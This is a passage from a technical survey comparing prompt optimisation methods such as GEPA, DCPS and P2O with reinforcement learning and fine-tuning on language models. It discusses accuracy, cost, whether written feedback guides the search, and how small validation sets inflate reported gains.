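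Rollout counts leave out some of the resources each method uses. GRPO needs extra computation and memory to calculate gradients from its rollouts. GEPA calls an optimiser model, between 17 and 90 times per task in the Qwen3 8B searches. The number of rollouts is a good measure of cost when each one uses an expensive tool or a human rater, but less so when a cluster can cheaply generate thousands of short answers.

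### What longer training achieves

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study whose lead researchers include Agrawal, gave reinforcement learning a much larger budget. It also used Qwen3 8B, with a variant of GRPO and 256 rollouts per step. The tasks included CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, and a hard version of HoVer. On CodeIO, the study compared the methods after 1,100 steps, or about 282,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the GEPA study.

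| Accuracy (%) | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, original prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training (both, alternating) | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as GEPA on both tasks. In the GEPA study, GEPA beat GRPO by 13.7 points on ordinary HoVer. The difference in budget is the most likely reason for the reversal, although the questions and the system also differed. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights.

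Long training also brought large gains on mathematics. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, using 300,000 rollouts on 5,000 problems, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 47.0% to 59.2%. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 22.1% to 37.1%. They did not test an optimised prompt without training, but GEPA gained less than 5 points on AIME 2025 in the earlier study.

Prompt optimisation looks better when a developer has a few hundred examples and a few thousand rollouts, and reinforcement learning looks better with a hundred times as many. Researchers haven't yet compared the two on a common set of tasks with amounts of data in between.

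Few studies compare prompt optimisation with LoRA on the same model. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) used both GEPA and LoRA to study questions that contain false assumptions. But it used GEPA only on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B, and LoRA only on Qwen2.5-7B, because the researchers lacked the resources to run either method on all their models.

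### Optimising prompts and weights together

In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) compared prompt optimisation with fine-tuning on the same three open models. They used HotpotQA, GSM8K and Iris, a small dataset in which the model identifies a flower's species from its measurements. To optimise the prompt, they had DSPy search for good demonstrations. To fine-tune the weights, they ran the system on the training questions, kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, and trained a LoRA correction on those. They then combined the methods in three orders: prompt then weights, weights then prompt, and prompt, weights and prompt again.

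The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs. Soylu and colleagues also tried optimising the prompt twice and the weights twice, so each cell shows the best variant of its kind.

| Accuracy (%) | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 33.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 47.7 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Iris | 59.3 | 38.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, HotpotQA | 33.3 | 13.0 | 34.8 |
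| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 26.0 | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, Iris | 64.0 | no result | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Iris | 82.0 | 39.3 | 79.3 |

Combining prompt optimisation with fine-tuning did best in seven of the nine cases. But in five of those seven, it beat the best prompt-only result by 1.5 points or less, and the Iris test set has only 50 flowers. The comparison also slightly favours the combination, because it sets the best of three orders of combining the two methods against the best of two prompt-only variants. No order was consistently best.

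Prompt optimisation alone beat weight training alone wherever both had a result, but the weight training had few examples to use. Llama 2 solved about 13% of HotpotQA questions with the plain prompt, so roughly 130 of its 1,000 training questions would have produced a usable example. It got nothing right on Iris, which left no examples to train on. Training on a model's own successes mostly reinforces what it can already do, and developers who have correct outputs for the model to imitate might see a different result.

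### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari and colleagues alternate the two kinds of optimisation throughout training instead of doing one after the other. They call the prompts "fast weights" because the optimiser can change them quickly, and the model's parameters "slow weights". Fast-Slow Training repeats this cycle:

1. GEPA runs on the current model and returns a set of four or eight prompts that do well on different questions.
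2. For each training question, the model writes eight answers, divided equally among the prompts.
3. The training program compares all eight answers with their common average, as in GRPO, and updates the weights.
4. After six updates, GEPA starts again from the existing prompts, because the model has changed and the old prompts may no longer suit it.

The alternation seems to matter, since running GEPA once and then training with the best prompt gave almost the same accuracy as training alone (see the table above). Tiwari and colleagues think that the model eventually learns through reinforcement learning what the prompt would have provided. Giving that single GEPA stage as many rollouts as Fast-Slow Training uses over a whole 300-step run did not help.

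Running GEPA after reinforcement learning worked better than running it before, but not as well as Fast-Slow Training. On HoVer-hard, the success rate of single attempts was 16.4% with reinforcement learning alone, 19.3% when GEPA followed it, and 21.2% with Fast-Slow Training.

Prompts help most when the model starts out failing almost every time. On a synthetic graph path-finding task, plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 steps because nearly all the answers in each group were wrong. With Fast-Slow Training, rewards began to rise at about step 50. GEPA used comments on where a path broke down to write prompts that helped the model solve a few problems, which gave the training some correct answers to reinforce.

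Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at learning its next task. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics, then used plain reinforcement learning to train them on HoVer-hard. The model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and stayed there. The model trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer-hard nearly as well as a model that had skipped the mathematics stage.

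The drawback of Fast-Slow Training is that the model comes to depend on its prompt. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored only 11.6% with the original prompt, compared with 16.4% for reinforcement learning alone. A developer who uses these weights therefore has to pay for the long prompt on every call.

### P2O: moving the prompt's benefit into the weights

Lu and colleagues wanted to use optimised prompts during training and drop them afterwards. Their method, P2O, treats a training problem as hard if the model solves it at most once in six attempts. GEPA then searches for prompts that help with these hard problems, and the model attempts the problems with those prompts in its input in the next pass through the data.

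The important step comes when the program updates the weights. It computes the probability of each answer as if the model had seen only the original problem. If $\tilde{x}$ is the problem with the added prompt, $x$ the problem alone and $\tilde{y}$ an answer that the model wrote after reading $\tilde{x}$, the update follows

$$A(x,\tilde{y})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $\tilde{y}$ after reading $x$. The model thus learns to produce, without help, an answer that it first found with help. The program skips any token that the added prompt made more than about 100 times likelier or 10 times less likely, since such tokens can destabilise training.

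With the smaller Qwen3 4B and 5,000 problems from the DeepMath dataset, P2O averaged 63.0% on the six benchmarks and GRPO averaged 54.8%. GEPA's searches add about two attempts per problem in each pass, so GRPO with eight attempts per problem is a fairer comparison, and it scored 54.9%. When Lu and colleagues instead computed the probabilities with the added prompt still in the input, a version of P2O fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on another dataset, about 5 points below plain GRPO.

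Some of these differences may be noise. On that other dataset, GRPO scored 60.5% with six attempts per problem and 56.4% with eight, although extra attempts should not make training worse. P2O's lead of 8 points on DeepMath is too large to explain this way, but its leads of 4 or 5 points elsewhere are less certain.

Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen3 4B learned more from prompts written by an untrained copy of itself than from prompts written by Kimi-K2, a much stronger model. The gap was 4.5 points on the 5,000 DeepMath problems and about 1 point or less in three other tests. They suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to its own way of reasoning. In prompt optimisation without training, by contrast, a stronger critic has usually helped.

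Soylu and colleagues had used a simpler form of the same idea, replacing the optimised prompt with a plain one in their training examples. *WHALE* (2026) continues the research on joint optimisation by tuning the weights together with the harness, the software around the model.

### What the methods cost

The table compares published runs on five measures. Several figures are calculations from the published settings, such as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Researchers usually report calls to the optimiser model instead of tokens.

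| Run | Training and validation data | GPU hours | Rollouts | Optimiser calls | Added cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA (Agrawal and colleagues) | 450 questions | not reported | 6,871 | 64 | longer prompt |
| GRPO, HotpotQA (Agrawal and colleagues) | 450 questions | not reported | 24,000, plus validation | none | none |
| LoRA on own successes, HotpotQA (Soylu and colleagues) | 1,000 questions | not reported | about 1,000 | none | none |
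| Reinforcement learning, CodeIO (Tiwari and colleagues) | 32 questions a step | about 400 | about 282,000 | none | none |
| Fast-Slow Training, CodeIO (Tiwari and colleagues) | 32 questions a step | about 800 | about 409,000 | about 1,060 | longer prompt |
| P2O, DeepMath (Lu and colleagues) | 5,000 problems | not reported | up to 400,000 | not reported | none |

Both CodeIO rows are for 1,100 steps on eight H100 processors. Fast-Slow Training took twice as long per step as reinforcement learning alone, but it matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning in a third as many steps. It therefore used about a third less processor time and half as many rollouts to reach that accuracy. Its calls to the optimiser model, GPT-5.2, cost less than $10 per training run.

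Optimiser tokens are a small part of GEPA's cost too. If each of the 64 optimiser calls on HotpotQA used 10,000 tokens and each of the 6,871 rollouts used 2,000, the calls would use 640,000 tokens and the rollouts nearly 14 million. A developer who uses an API needs no processors of their own. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA's searches for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, or about $14 per task.

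### Paying for a longer prompt

The search is a one-off expense, but the optimised prompt adds to the cost of every request. One of the prompts from Fast-Slow Training on HoVer-hard runs to about 700 words, or something like 1,000 tokens. Over a million calls, 1,000 extra tokens add up to

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

input tokens. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million, this comes to $500, far more than the $14 search. Many providers charge less for text that is identical at the start of every request, which an optimised instruction usually is. A 90% discount would reduce the $500 to $50. In a system with several prompts, each one adds its own cost.

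For comparison, 400 GPU hours at an illustrative $2 an hour cost $800. If training and prompt optimisation gave the same accuracy, training would pay for itself after about 1.6 million calls, or about 16 million with the discount. Hosting a fine-tuned model can cost more than using a shared one, which would raise these figures. By this estimate, a developer with modest traffic has reason to try the prompt first, while one with very heavy traffic has reason to train even if the prompt is just as accurate.

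Some methods limit the running cost by penalising long prompts during the search. CAPO (Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization, 2025) subtracts a length penalty from each candidate's score. If the penalty is 1 point per 500 tokens, a prompt 1,000 tokens longer than its rival has to be more than 2 points more accurate to win. The right penalty depends on how many calls the developer expects, since 1,000 extra tokens add little to the bill for a tool that runs a hundred times a day.

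Penalising prompt length need not reduce accuracy much. Among the optimisers that Agrawal and colleagues compared, those with higher average scores tended to produce shorter prompts, mostly because GEPA does not use demonstrations.

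## Does the written criticism do the work?

ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA combine written criticism with testing, so when a final prompt works well, the credit could belong to either.

Agrawal and colleagues are among those who think a written account of what went wrong helps by showing the optimiser model how to change the prompt. Others suspect that a capable model writes a decent prompt once it knows the task, and that testing many candidates accounts for the rest of the improvement. If they are right, developers could skip the evaluators that comment on each answer and the long traces that the optimiser model reads.

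The two views imply different results when feedback is wrong or missing. In ordinary training, a model trained on wrong labels gives wrong answers, and a model without labels has nothing to learn from. If written feedback behaves like a gradient, wrong comments should lead to bad prompts, and removing the comments should leave the search with no direction. If the optimiser model mostly relies on its prior knowledge, wrong or missing feedback should have little effect on the score, which should depend more on how many candidates the program tests.

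### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues tested these predictions directly in December 2025. They use the name "gradient hypothesis" for the claim that a language model's feedback behaves like a gradient and that a program can apply the chain rule to it. The chain rule is the rule of calculus that lets back-propagation carry a gradient from the end of a computation to its beginning. Their standard optimiser imitates it with three requests to the model:

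1. How could the answer $\hat{y}$ change to get a better evaluation $\mathcal{L}$? The reply stands in for $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \hat{y}$.
2. How could the prompt $\theta$ change so that the answer improves in that way? The reply stands in for $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \theta$.
3. Update the prompt with this feedback.

They then ran versions that each break part of the analogy. One replaces the three requests with a single request to rewrite the prompt based on the evaluation. Another gives the optimiser a wrong answer as the correct one for every training question, and a third gives it no correct answers. The remaining versions use no training questions and ask the model either to rephrase the current prompt or to improve it.

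The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for every step. The three datasets were GPQA Diamond and two sets from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Web of Lies consists of puzzles about who is lying, and Multistep Arithmetic uses invented operators. Each search ran for ten rounds of three questions. In the unvalidated settings, the program adopted every new prompt without testing it, and Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials of each setting. In the validated settings, the program wrote three prompts a round and adopted the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. These settings had only five trials each because they used far more tokens.

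Wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons, which covered all three datasets, both kinds of request and both settings. Leaving the answers out reduced accuracy only on Web of Lies without validation. The three-request routine beat the single request only under the same conditions (p = 0.004). On Multistep Arithmetic the single request looked slightly better, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

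The optimiser model apparently benefited from seeing real attempts at the training questions, even when it had false information about which attempts were right. Asking the model to rephrase the prompt did not help on any dataset. Asking it to improve the prompt without seeing any questions helped on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, but the three-request routine did better still on Multistep Arithmetic and, when run without validation, on Web of Lies.

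The validated comparisons had only five trials each, so finding no loss in them is weak evidence that there was none. For a loss of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call large, the probability of detecting it (the statistical power) was 0.79 for each unvalidated comparison but 0.12 for each validated one. A validated comparison would therefore miss even a large loss about seven times in eight. This is a serious gap because ProTeGi and GEPA always test their candidates, and the evidence from Melcer and colleagues is strong only for searches that do not.

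Two further results fit badly with the gradient hypothesis. When Melcer and colleagues continued the search for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas ordinary training would have started to memorise them. The optimiser also failed to learn answers that were consistently wrong. Yang and colleagues had seen OPRO's scores rise over many more steps, but with older models. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a modern model writes a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt, so it has less to add later.

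### What the optimiser learns instead

Their explanation is that optimisation mostly fixes the answer format and the general method, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or for answers that fit the length limit. It rarely picks up anything from a particular question, so a wrong answer to that question does little damage. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) reports a similar finding. The experiment reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the outside evaluations given to the optimiser, and the model's own comments on each turn partly made up for the errors.

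One prompt that did very well on Web of Lies shows how a false comment can help. The right answer to these puzzles is "unknown" when it is impossible to tell whether a person is lying. The prompt had eight sections, and testing each section alone, and the prompt without it, showed that the third mattered most. That section told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because the puzzles always have definite answers, which is false. Melcer and colleagues traced this instruction to a round in which a language model, acting as the critic, marked three "unknown" answers wrong and insisted that all three people were telling the truth. In fact, one person's status was impossible to determine.

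The instruction still raised accuracy, because Claude answered "unknown" far too often and was usually wrong when it did. Searches that used the correct answers produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up, and Claude often didn't follow it. The criticism did steer the prompt here, since it identified a real habit of the model. But the gain came from an exaggeration that a developer reading the prompt would probably have deleted.

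In a follow-up experiment on Web of Lies, searches that tested five candidates a round beat unvalidated searches (p = 0.0014), but searches that tested only one candidate and rejected it if it was worse did not (p = 0.44). In this case, the benefit of validation came mostly from having more chances to find a good prompt, as the selection view predicts.

### Proposing and selecting without criticism

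In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reduced optimisers to the part they all share. His control, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), follows APE. In each round it shows a frozen optimiser model some random training examples with their answers, but none of the target model's mistakes, and asks for a new prompt. It scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples and keeps it if it beats the best so far.

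For systems with several steps, Chen compared this control with GEPA on GEPA's six tasks. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Task | Seed prompts | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA's rollouts | DCPS's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
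| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The averages were identical, and DCPS cost $7.70 per task against $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, the averages were close, at 62.05 for DCPS and 62.46 for GEPA.

The two methods tied overall because each led on different benchmarks. DCPS was ahead on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA with both models. GEPA was ahead on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, and on AIME with Qwen3 8B. Any one of these leads could be due to chance, since the comparison uses single runs. With 300 test questions, the number Agrawal and colleagues used for HotpotQA, a 6-point gap is about one and a half standard errors. But chance is a less likely explanation for the same method leading with both models on five benchmarks.

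All of the saving in rollouts comes from the five tasks other than HoVer. On those five, DCPS averaged 700 rollouts and GEPA about 3,300. On HoVer, DCPS scored only 45.67 after 620 rollouts, so Chen extended the search to GEPA's budget. Extending the HotpotQA search to 6,120 rollouts raised DCPS's score with GPT-4.1 mini from 59.00 to 63.67, which almost closed the gap. With Qwen3 8B, the same extension lowered the score by a point.

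The HoVer result fits poorly with the feedback view. GEPA received the evaluator's list of missing documents, which is about as specific as feedback gets, but at the same budget it scored lower than a method that never saw such a list. PUPA scores answers on quality and on keeping private details private, and the evaluator's comment only breaks the score into those two parts. There DCPS found a short rule for removing private details, while GEPA's much longer prompt included exceptions learned from its traces that did not suit the test questions.

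The audit doesn't show why GEPA did better on the reasoning tasks, because DCPS omits the criticism, the traces, and GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to edit all at once. When Agrawal and colleagues varied only that rule, it accounted for about half of GEPA's gain, so GEPA's lead on HotpotQA may come more from the rule than from the criticism.

### Removing the training from StablePrompt

Chen also ran a simpler test, removing only the weight updates from StablePrompt, a 2024 method that trains a language model to write prompts. In StablePrompt, the writer model is given a few random examples and proposes prompts, which the target model tries out. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then updates the writer's weights so that it produces high-scoring prompts more often. The version without these updates is called DCPS. Both the writer and the target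 were Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model.

The training made almost no difference on classification. The average score on six standard datasets was 76.7 with training and 77.1 without it, and on a group of BIG-Bench classification tasks it was 57.6 with training and 57.2 without. Without training there are no gradients to store, so the search fits on a cheaper processor and costs about a third as much, at $1.35 to $1.93 a run instead of $4.76 to $5.96.

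The training did help elsewhere, adding 2.3 points on BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, 1.8 points on MMLU and 4.4 points on the 24 short language exercises that Zhou and colleagues had used for APE. On those exercises, DCPS caught up when Chen ran it for 100 passes through the data instead of 30, at a cost of $5.90 against $9.98. A longer search can therefore provide some of the same benefit as the training. Chen did not run StablePrompt for 100 passes, which might have put it ahead again.

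This experiment tests learning from scores rather than from written criticism. It shows how well proposing and selecting prompts can work without that criticism, even when a small and fairly weak model writes them.

### Which edits help which tasks

If optimisers mostly add general advice, that advice should suit some tasks and not others. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for this pattern in about 20,000 records from real searches, each pairing a prompt with its next revision and the change in accuracy. DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser produced 2,095 of the records, and TextGrad and GEPA produced 17,708. The data cover 11 benchmarks and five models.

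For each type of edit, they compared revisions that included it with revisions that did not. They weighted the records so that both groups started from similar prompts, with similar length, room for improvement and so on. They ran dozens of such comparisons on the DSPy records, and four results survived a correction for the number of tests:

- On arithmetic, revisions that inserted reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" gained 10.3 points less than other revisions.
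- On logic tasks, requests to be brief or simple went with 8.3 points less.
- On tasks that go through a sequence, such as joining the last letters of several words, redundant information went with 6.0 points less.
- On the same sequence tasks, asking the model to monitor its own reasoning went with 6.2 points more.

These figures need caution. The models already solved 97% of the arithmetic questions, so revisions could mostly only lower accuracy, and nearly all of the arithmetic effect came from MultiArith, not GSM8K. Gong and Wen use word count as a check on GPT-4o's ratings of prompt redundancy, but it had the opposite sign on the sequence tasks. Revisions usually change several things at once. An optimiser may also add reminders after a run of failures, in which case the reminders are a result of poor performance, not its cause. Gong and Wen describe the results as associations.

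The pattern still fits the view that optimisation supplies general advice. A reminder to explain every step may help a model that skips steps but distract one that already solves the problem. The pattern doesn't settle whether criticism leads to better edits, because MIPROv2, the source of the main results, writes its instructions without reading failures. In the TextGrad and GEPA records, which do involve criticism, longer prompts again went with gains on sequence tasks and losses on questions that need several facts, though the effects were much smaller. Optimisers with and without criticism may therefore be making fairly similar edits.

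### The case for feedback

People who credit the feedback can reasonably reply that Melcer and colleagues tested feedback that contained little detail, on single-step tasks. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a full trace or a compiler's error message gives far more information about a failure than a score of 0. They add that human graders can explain their ratings too.

In the GEPA paper, Agrawal and colleagues also ran a version of MIPROv2 that writes only instructions, without demonstrations or criticism of failures. With GPT-4.1 mini, it came within 1 point of GEPA on IFBench and HoVer, and within 3 points on PUPA. It gained nothing on HotpotQA, where GEPA gained 31 points, and trailed GEPA by more than 10 points on AIME. HotpotQA and AIME are roughly the tasks that separated GEPA from DCPS in Chen's audit, so something in GEPA does seem to help with multi-step search and mathematics.

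GEPA's ablations can't show that the written criticism caused its gains, because none of them removed the feedback or replaced it with wrong feedback. In the same paper, TextGrad received the same evaluator comments, except those about a single step, which it can't use. With most of the same information but a different search method, TextGrad gained only about half as much as GEPA.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, ran the missing controls, though on molecules instead of prompts. In their program, a model tries to improve the best version so far, using all the earlier comments. An evaluator then compares the new version with the old one and explains its verdict. They argue that a search that learns only whether a candidate is better must try directions blindly, and that the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of ways a candidate can vary. A comment that points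 in roughly the right direction avoids this. They prove this only under idealised assumptions and offer the proof as motivation.

The molecule task was to find compounds that bind to a given protein and resemble drugs. The program ran for 1,000 steps, and its feedback included chemical measurements, similar known compounds and detailed results from docking software, which simulates how a molecule fits a protein:

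| Feedback | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.91 |
| Only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

For comparison, a score of 8.68 would put a molecule in the top 1% of a database of 260,000 compounds, and the database's best compounds averaged 9.89. The content of the comments clearly matters here, and wrong comments were worse than none. However, the results vary a good deal between runs. When Lee and colleagues shuffled a quarter of the comments, the score for one protein fell from 10.62 to 9.28, but when they shuffled half, it fell only to 10.21.

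These findings need not contradict those of Melcer and colleagues. A language model cannot predict how well a new molecule binds without the docking software, so the comments contain information that it lacks. But it already has much of the information needed to write instructions for logic puzzles, and can often solve a training question regardless of its label. Lee and colleagues also used their method to optimise prompts on four of GEPA's tasks, where it did about as well as GEPA (66.6 against 67.0 on average with GPT-4.1 mini), but they did not repeat the shuffling on those tasks.

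In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) defend a weaker form of the analogy. They call it "functional, not formal", but they think remedies from ordinary training help for the same reasons. They started from an earlier method that edits a list of rules after each failure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and applied the criticism for two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. The small models carried out tasks in simulated apps, researched questions on the web and ranked answers.

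Better diagnosis beat the starting method in most cases. One change had the critic classify each failure as a fixable gap, bad luck or an impossible task, and then name the root cause and the missing rule. This raised the score in seven of eight settings without any extra runs. Another change ran each task three times so that the critic could compare a success with a failure on the same task. It also helped in seven of eight settings, and raised GPT-5.4 Nano's ranking accuracy from 62.7% to 77.8%. Similarly, feedback on successes in MAPO worked at least as well as feedback on errors.

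The effects of the changes were not additive. Adding the structured diagnosis to the simple method improved GPT-5.4 Nano's ranking accuracy, but removing it from the complete method, which combined all the changes, also improved accuracy, by 12.6 points. The starting prompt mattered more. On the harder app tasks, the combined changes beat the simple method by 28.2 points when starting from an empty set of rules, 3.8 points from a decent one and 0.9 from a good one. Vassilyev and colleagues varied the quality of the criticism but never replaced it with shuffled comments, so their results show only that good criticism beats mediocre criticism.

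Other controls find small effects. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) sorts failures into categories and writes guidance for each. Shortening the guidance lowered performance by about 2 points, the largest drop among its ablations. Skipping the sorting and passing on ten failed runs directly lowered it by less. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of AdaGEPA that replaces the feedback example at random. On the customer-service dialogues, this version scored 0.83 points below ordinary GEPA and 1.12 points below AdaGEPA itself. Choosing the failures carefully therefore gained about 0.3 points over ordinary GEPA.

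### An experiment that would decide it

Nobody has yet removed only the criticism from a full search that validates its candidates, with enough repetitions to detect a loss. A suitable test would run GEPA four times over, with the same optimiser model, the same rule for choosing which prompt to edit, the same validation set and the same number of rollouts. Only the text that the optimiser model reads would change:

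- the traces with the evaluator's real comments
- the traces with comments that belong to other examples
- the traces with scores only
- training questions with their correct answers, but none of the target model's attempts, as in DCPS

If real comments did no better than shuffled ones, the criticism would not be guiding the search. If the version without any attempts also did worse than both, the benefit would come from seeing how the target model behaves, as the results of Melcer and colleagues suggest.

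The cost is manageable. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 26 searches per version, or 624 over GEPA's six tasks. At Chen's $11.34 a search, that is about $7,100. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would cost about $17,400. Melcer and colleagues spent about $42,500 at list prices on their experiment.

The choice of tasks would matter as much as the number of runs. Along with GEPA's six tasks, the test should include at least one whose rules the optimiser model cannot know in advance, such as a company's own system for sorting requests. The molecule results suggest that feedback helps most when it supplies facts the model lacks. If shuffled comments did just as well as real ones even on such a task, the gradient hypothesis for prompts would be hard to defend.

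## Do the gains hold on new questions, stronger models and other models?

Developers use optimised prompts on new questions, and often with a newer model than the one in the published experiment. Sceptics expect the gain to shrink in both cases. They argue that strong models already do what a plain instruction asks, so a better prompt adds little. They also suspect that many reported gains are luck, because an optimiser picks the best of many candidates scored on the same few examples.

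### How much headroom a strong model leaves

An optimiser can't gain more than the headroom, which is the gap between the starting prompt's score and the best score any prompt could reach. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* points out that nobody can measure this gap, because the best score is unknown. Finding a better prompt proves that the headroom was at least as large as the improvement, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a better prompt.

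Even so, there are signs that the room for improvement is often small. In a pilot for the same study, GEPA started from a hand-tuned prompt for HotpotQA and returned it unchanged after almost ten hours and 1,290 rollouts. Yang and Li (2026) report in *Compile as Hypothesis* that Qwen3.8 Flash solved all 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, so no prompt could raise its score there. By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 started from 27% when Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on AIME 2025.

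### Selection noise

Suppose that none of $k$ candidate prompts is really better than the seed prompt. Each candidate will still get some validation examples right that the seed got wrong, and the reverse, and the two rarely cancel exactly. Let $\sigma_\Delta$ be the standard deviation, across examples, of the candidate's score minus the seed's. Over $n$ examples, the average difference has a standard error of $\sigma_\Delta/\sqrt{n}$. The optimiser keeps the candidate with the largest average, and on average that candidate will appear to gain about

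$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

This apparent gain is selection noise. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* works it out for a GEPA search on HotpotQA with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters. The standard deviation was 0.181, the validation set had 100 examples, and GEPA ran nine candidates on all of them:

$$\frac{0.181}{\sqrt{100}} \times \sqrt{2\ln 9} = 0.0181 \times 2.10 \approx 0.038$$

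Luck alone should therefore produce a gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's best candidate gained 1.3 points on the validation set but scored 0.8 points below the seed prompt on 500 test questions.

The formula overestimates the gain expected from luck when there are few candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the square root is accurate only for large $k$. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true average of the largest of four normal draws is 1.03. For nine the true value is about 1.49, which lowers the estimate from 3.8 points to 2.7. A simulation in the DeepSeek study gave a similar result. The researchers took the real differences, subtracted their average, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of nine simulated candidates, repeating this 20,000 times. The median gain was 2.6 points, and 5% of the runs exceeded 4.6.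 GEPA's gain of 1.3 points was smaller than luck would usually give by either method.

The number of validation examples affects the noise much more than the number of candidates does. Going from 9 candidates to 90 raises the noise by about 43%, while cutting the validation set from 100 examples to 16 multiplies it by 2.5.

Hu and Tang measured the effect directly in GEPA. With the small Qwen3.5-4B as the target model, they scored the returned prompts on 600 examples not used in the search. TREC involves sorting questions into 50 types, and Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77.

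| GEPA with 16 validation examples | Gain on the validation set (points) | Gain on 600 unused examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, plain seed prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, plain seed prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, plain seed prompt | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, strong starting prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, strong starting prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation examples and the plain seed prompt, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. The larger validation set didn't lead GEPA to better prompts. Even with 2,250 rollouts, its real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256, probably because validating on fewer examples left enough rollouts to try ten times as many candidates. MIPROv2, whose candidate instructions stay largely the same whatever the validation set, did benefit, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A small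 validation set therefore inflates the measured gain and sometimes also leads to a worse prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reported scores on separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't affect GEPA's published results.

In Hu and Tang's own optimisation loops, accepting only edits that passed a significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with one target model and 12.3 with another, because the test rejected many good edits along with the bad ones. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 examples that the search had never used worked better and took less compute, at 128 rollouts. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too imprecise to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points, for which they recommend a few hundred examples.

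Chen also found higher scores on validation than on test with DCPS, the control that proposes prompts without seeing any errors. On IFBench, its prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on the validation examples and 51.5% on the test. Part of that gap is probably due to the data, since IFBench's test uses kinds of constraint that its training material lacks. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. When Chen tripled the LiveBench-Math search from 620 to 1,860 rollouts, the validation score rose and the test score fell. On AIME with Qwen3 8B, using the first 15 validation questions instead of a random 15 led to a prompt that scored 73.3% on those questions and 46.0% on the test, slightly below the seed prompt's 47.3%.

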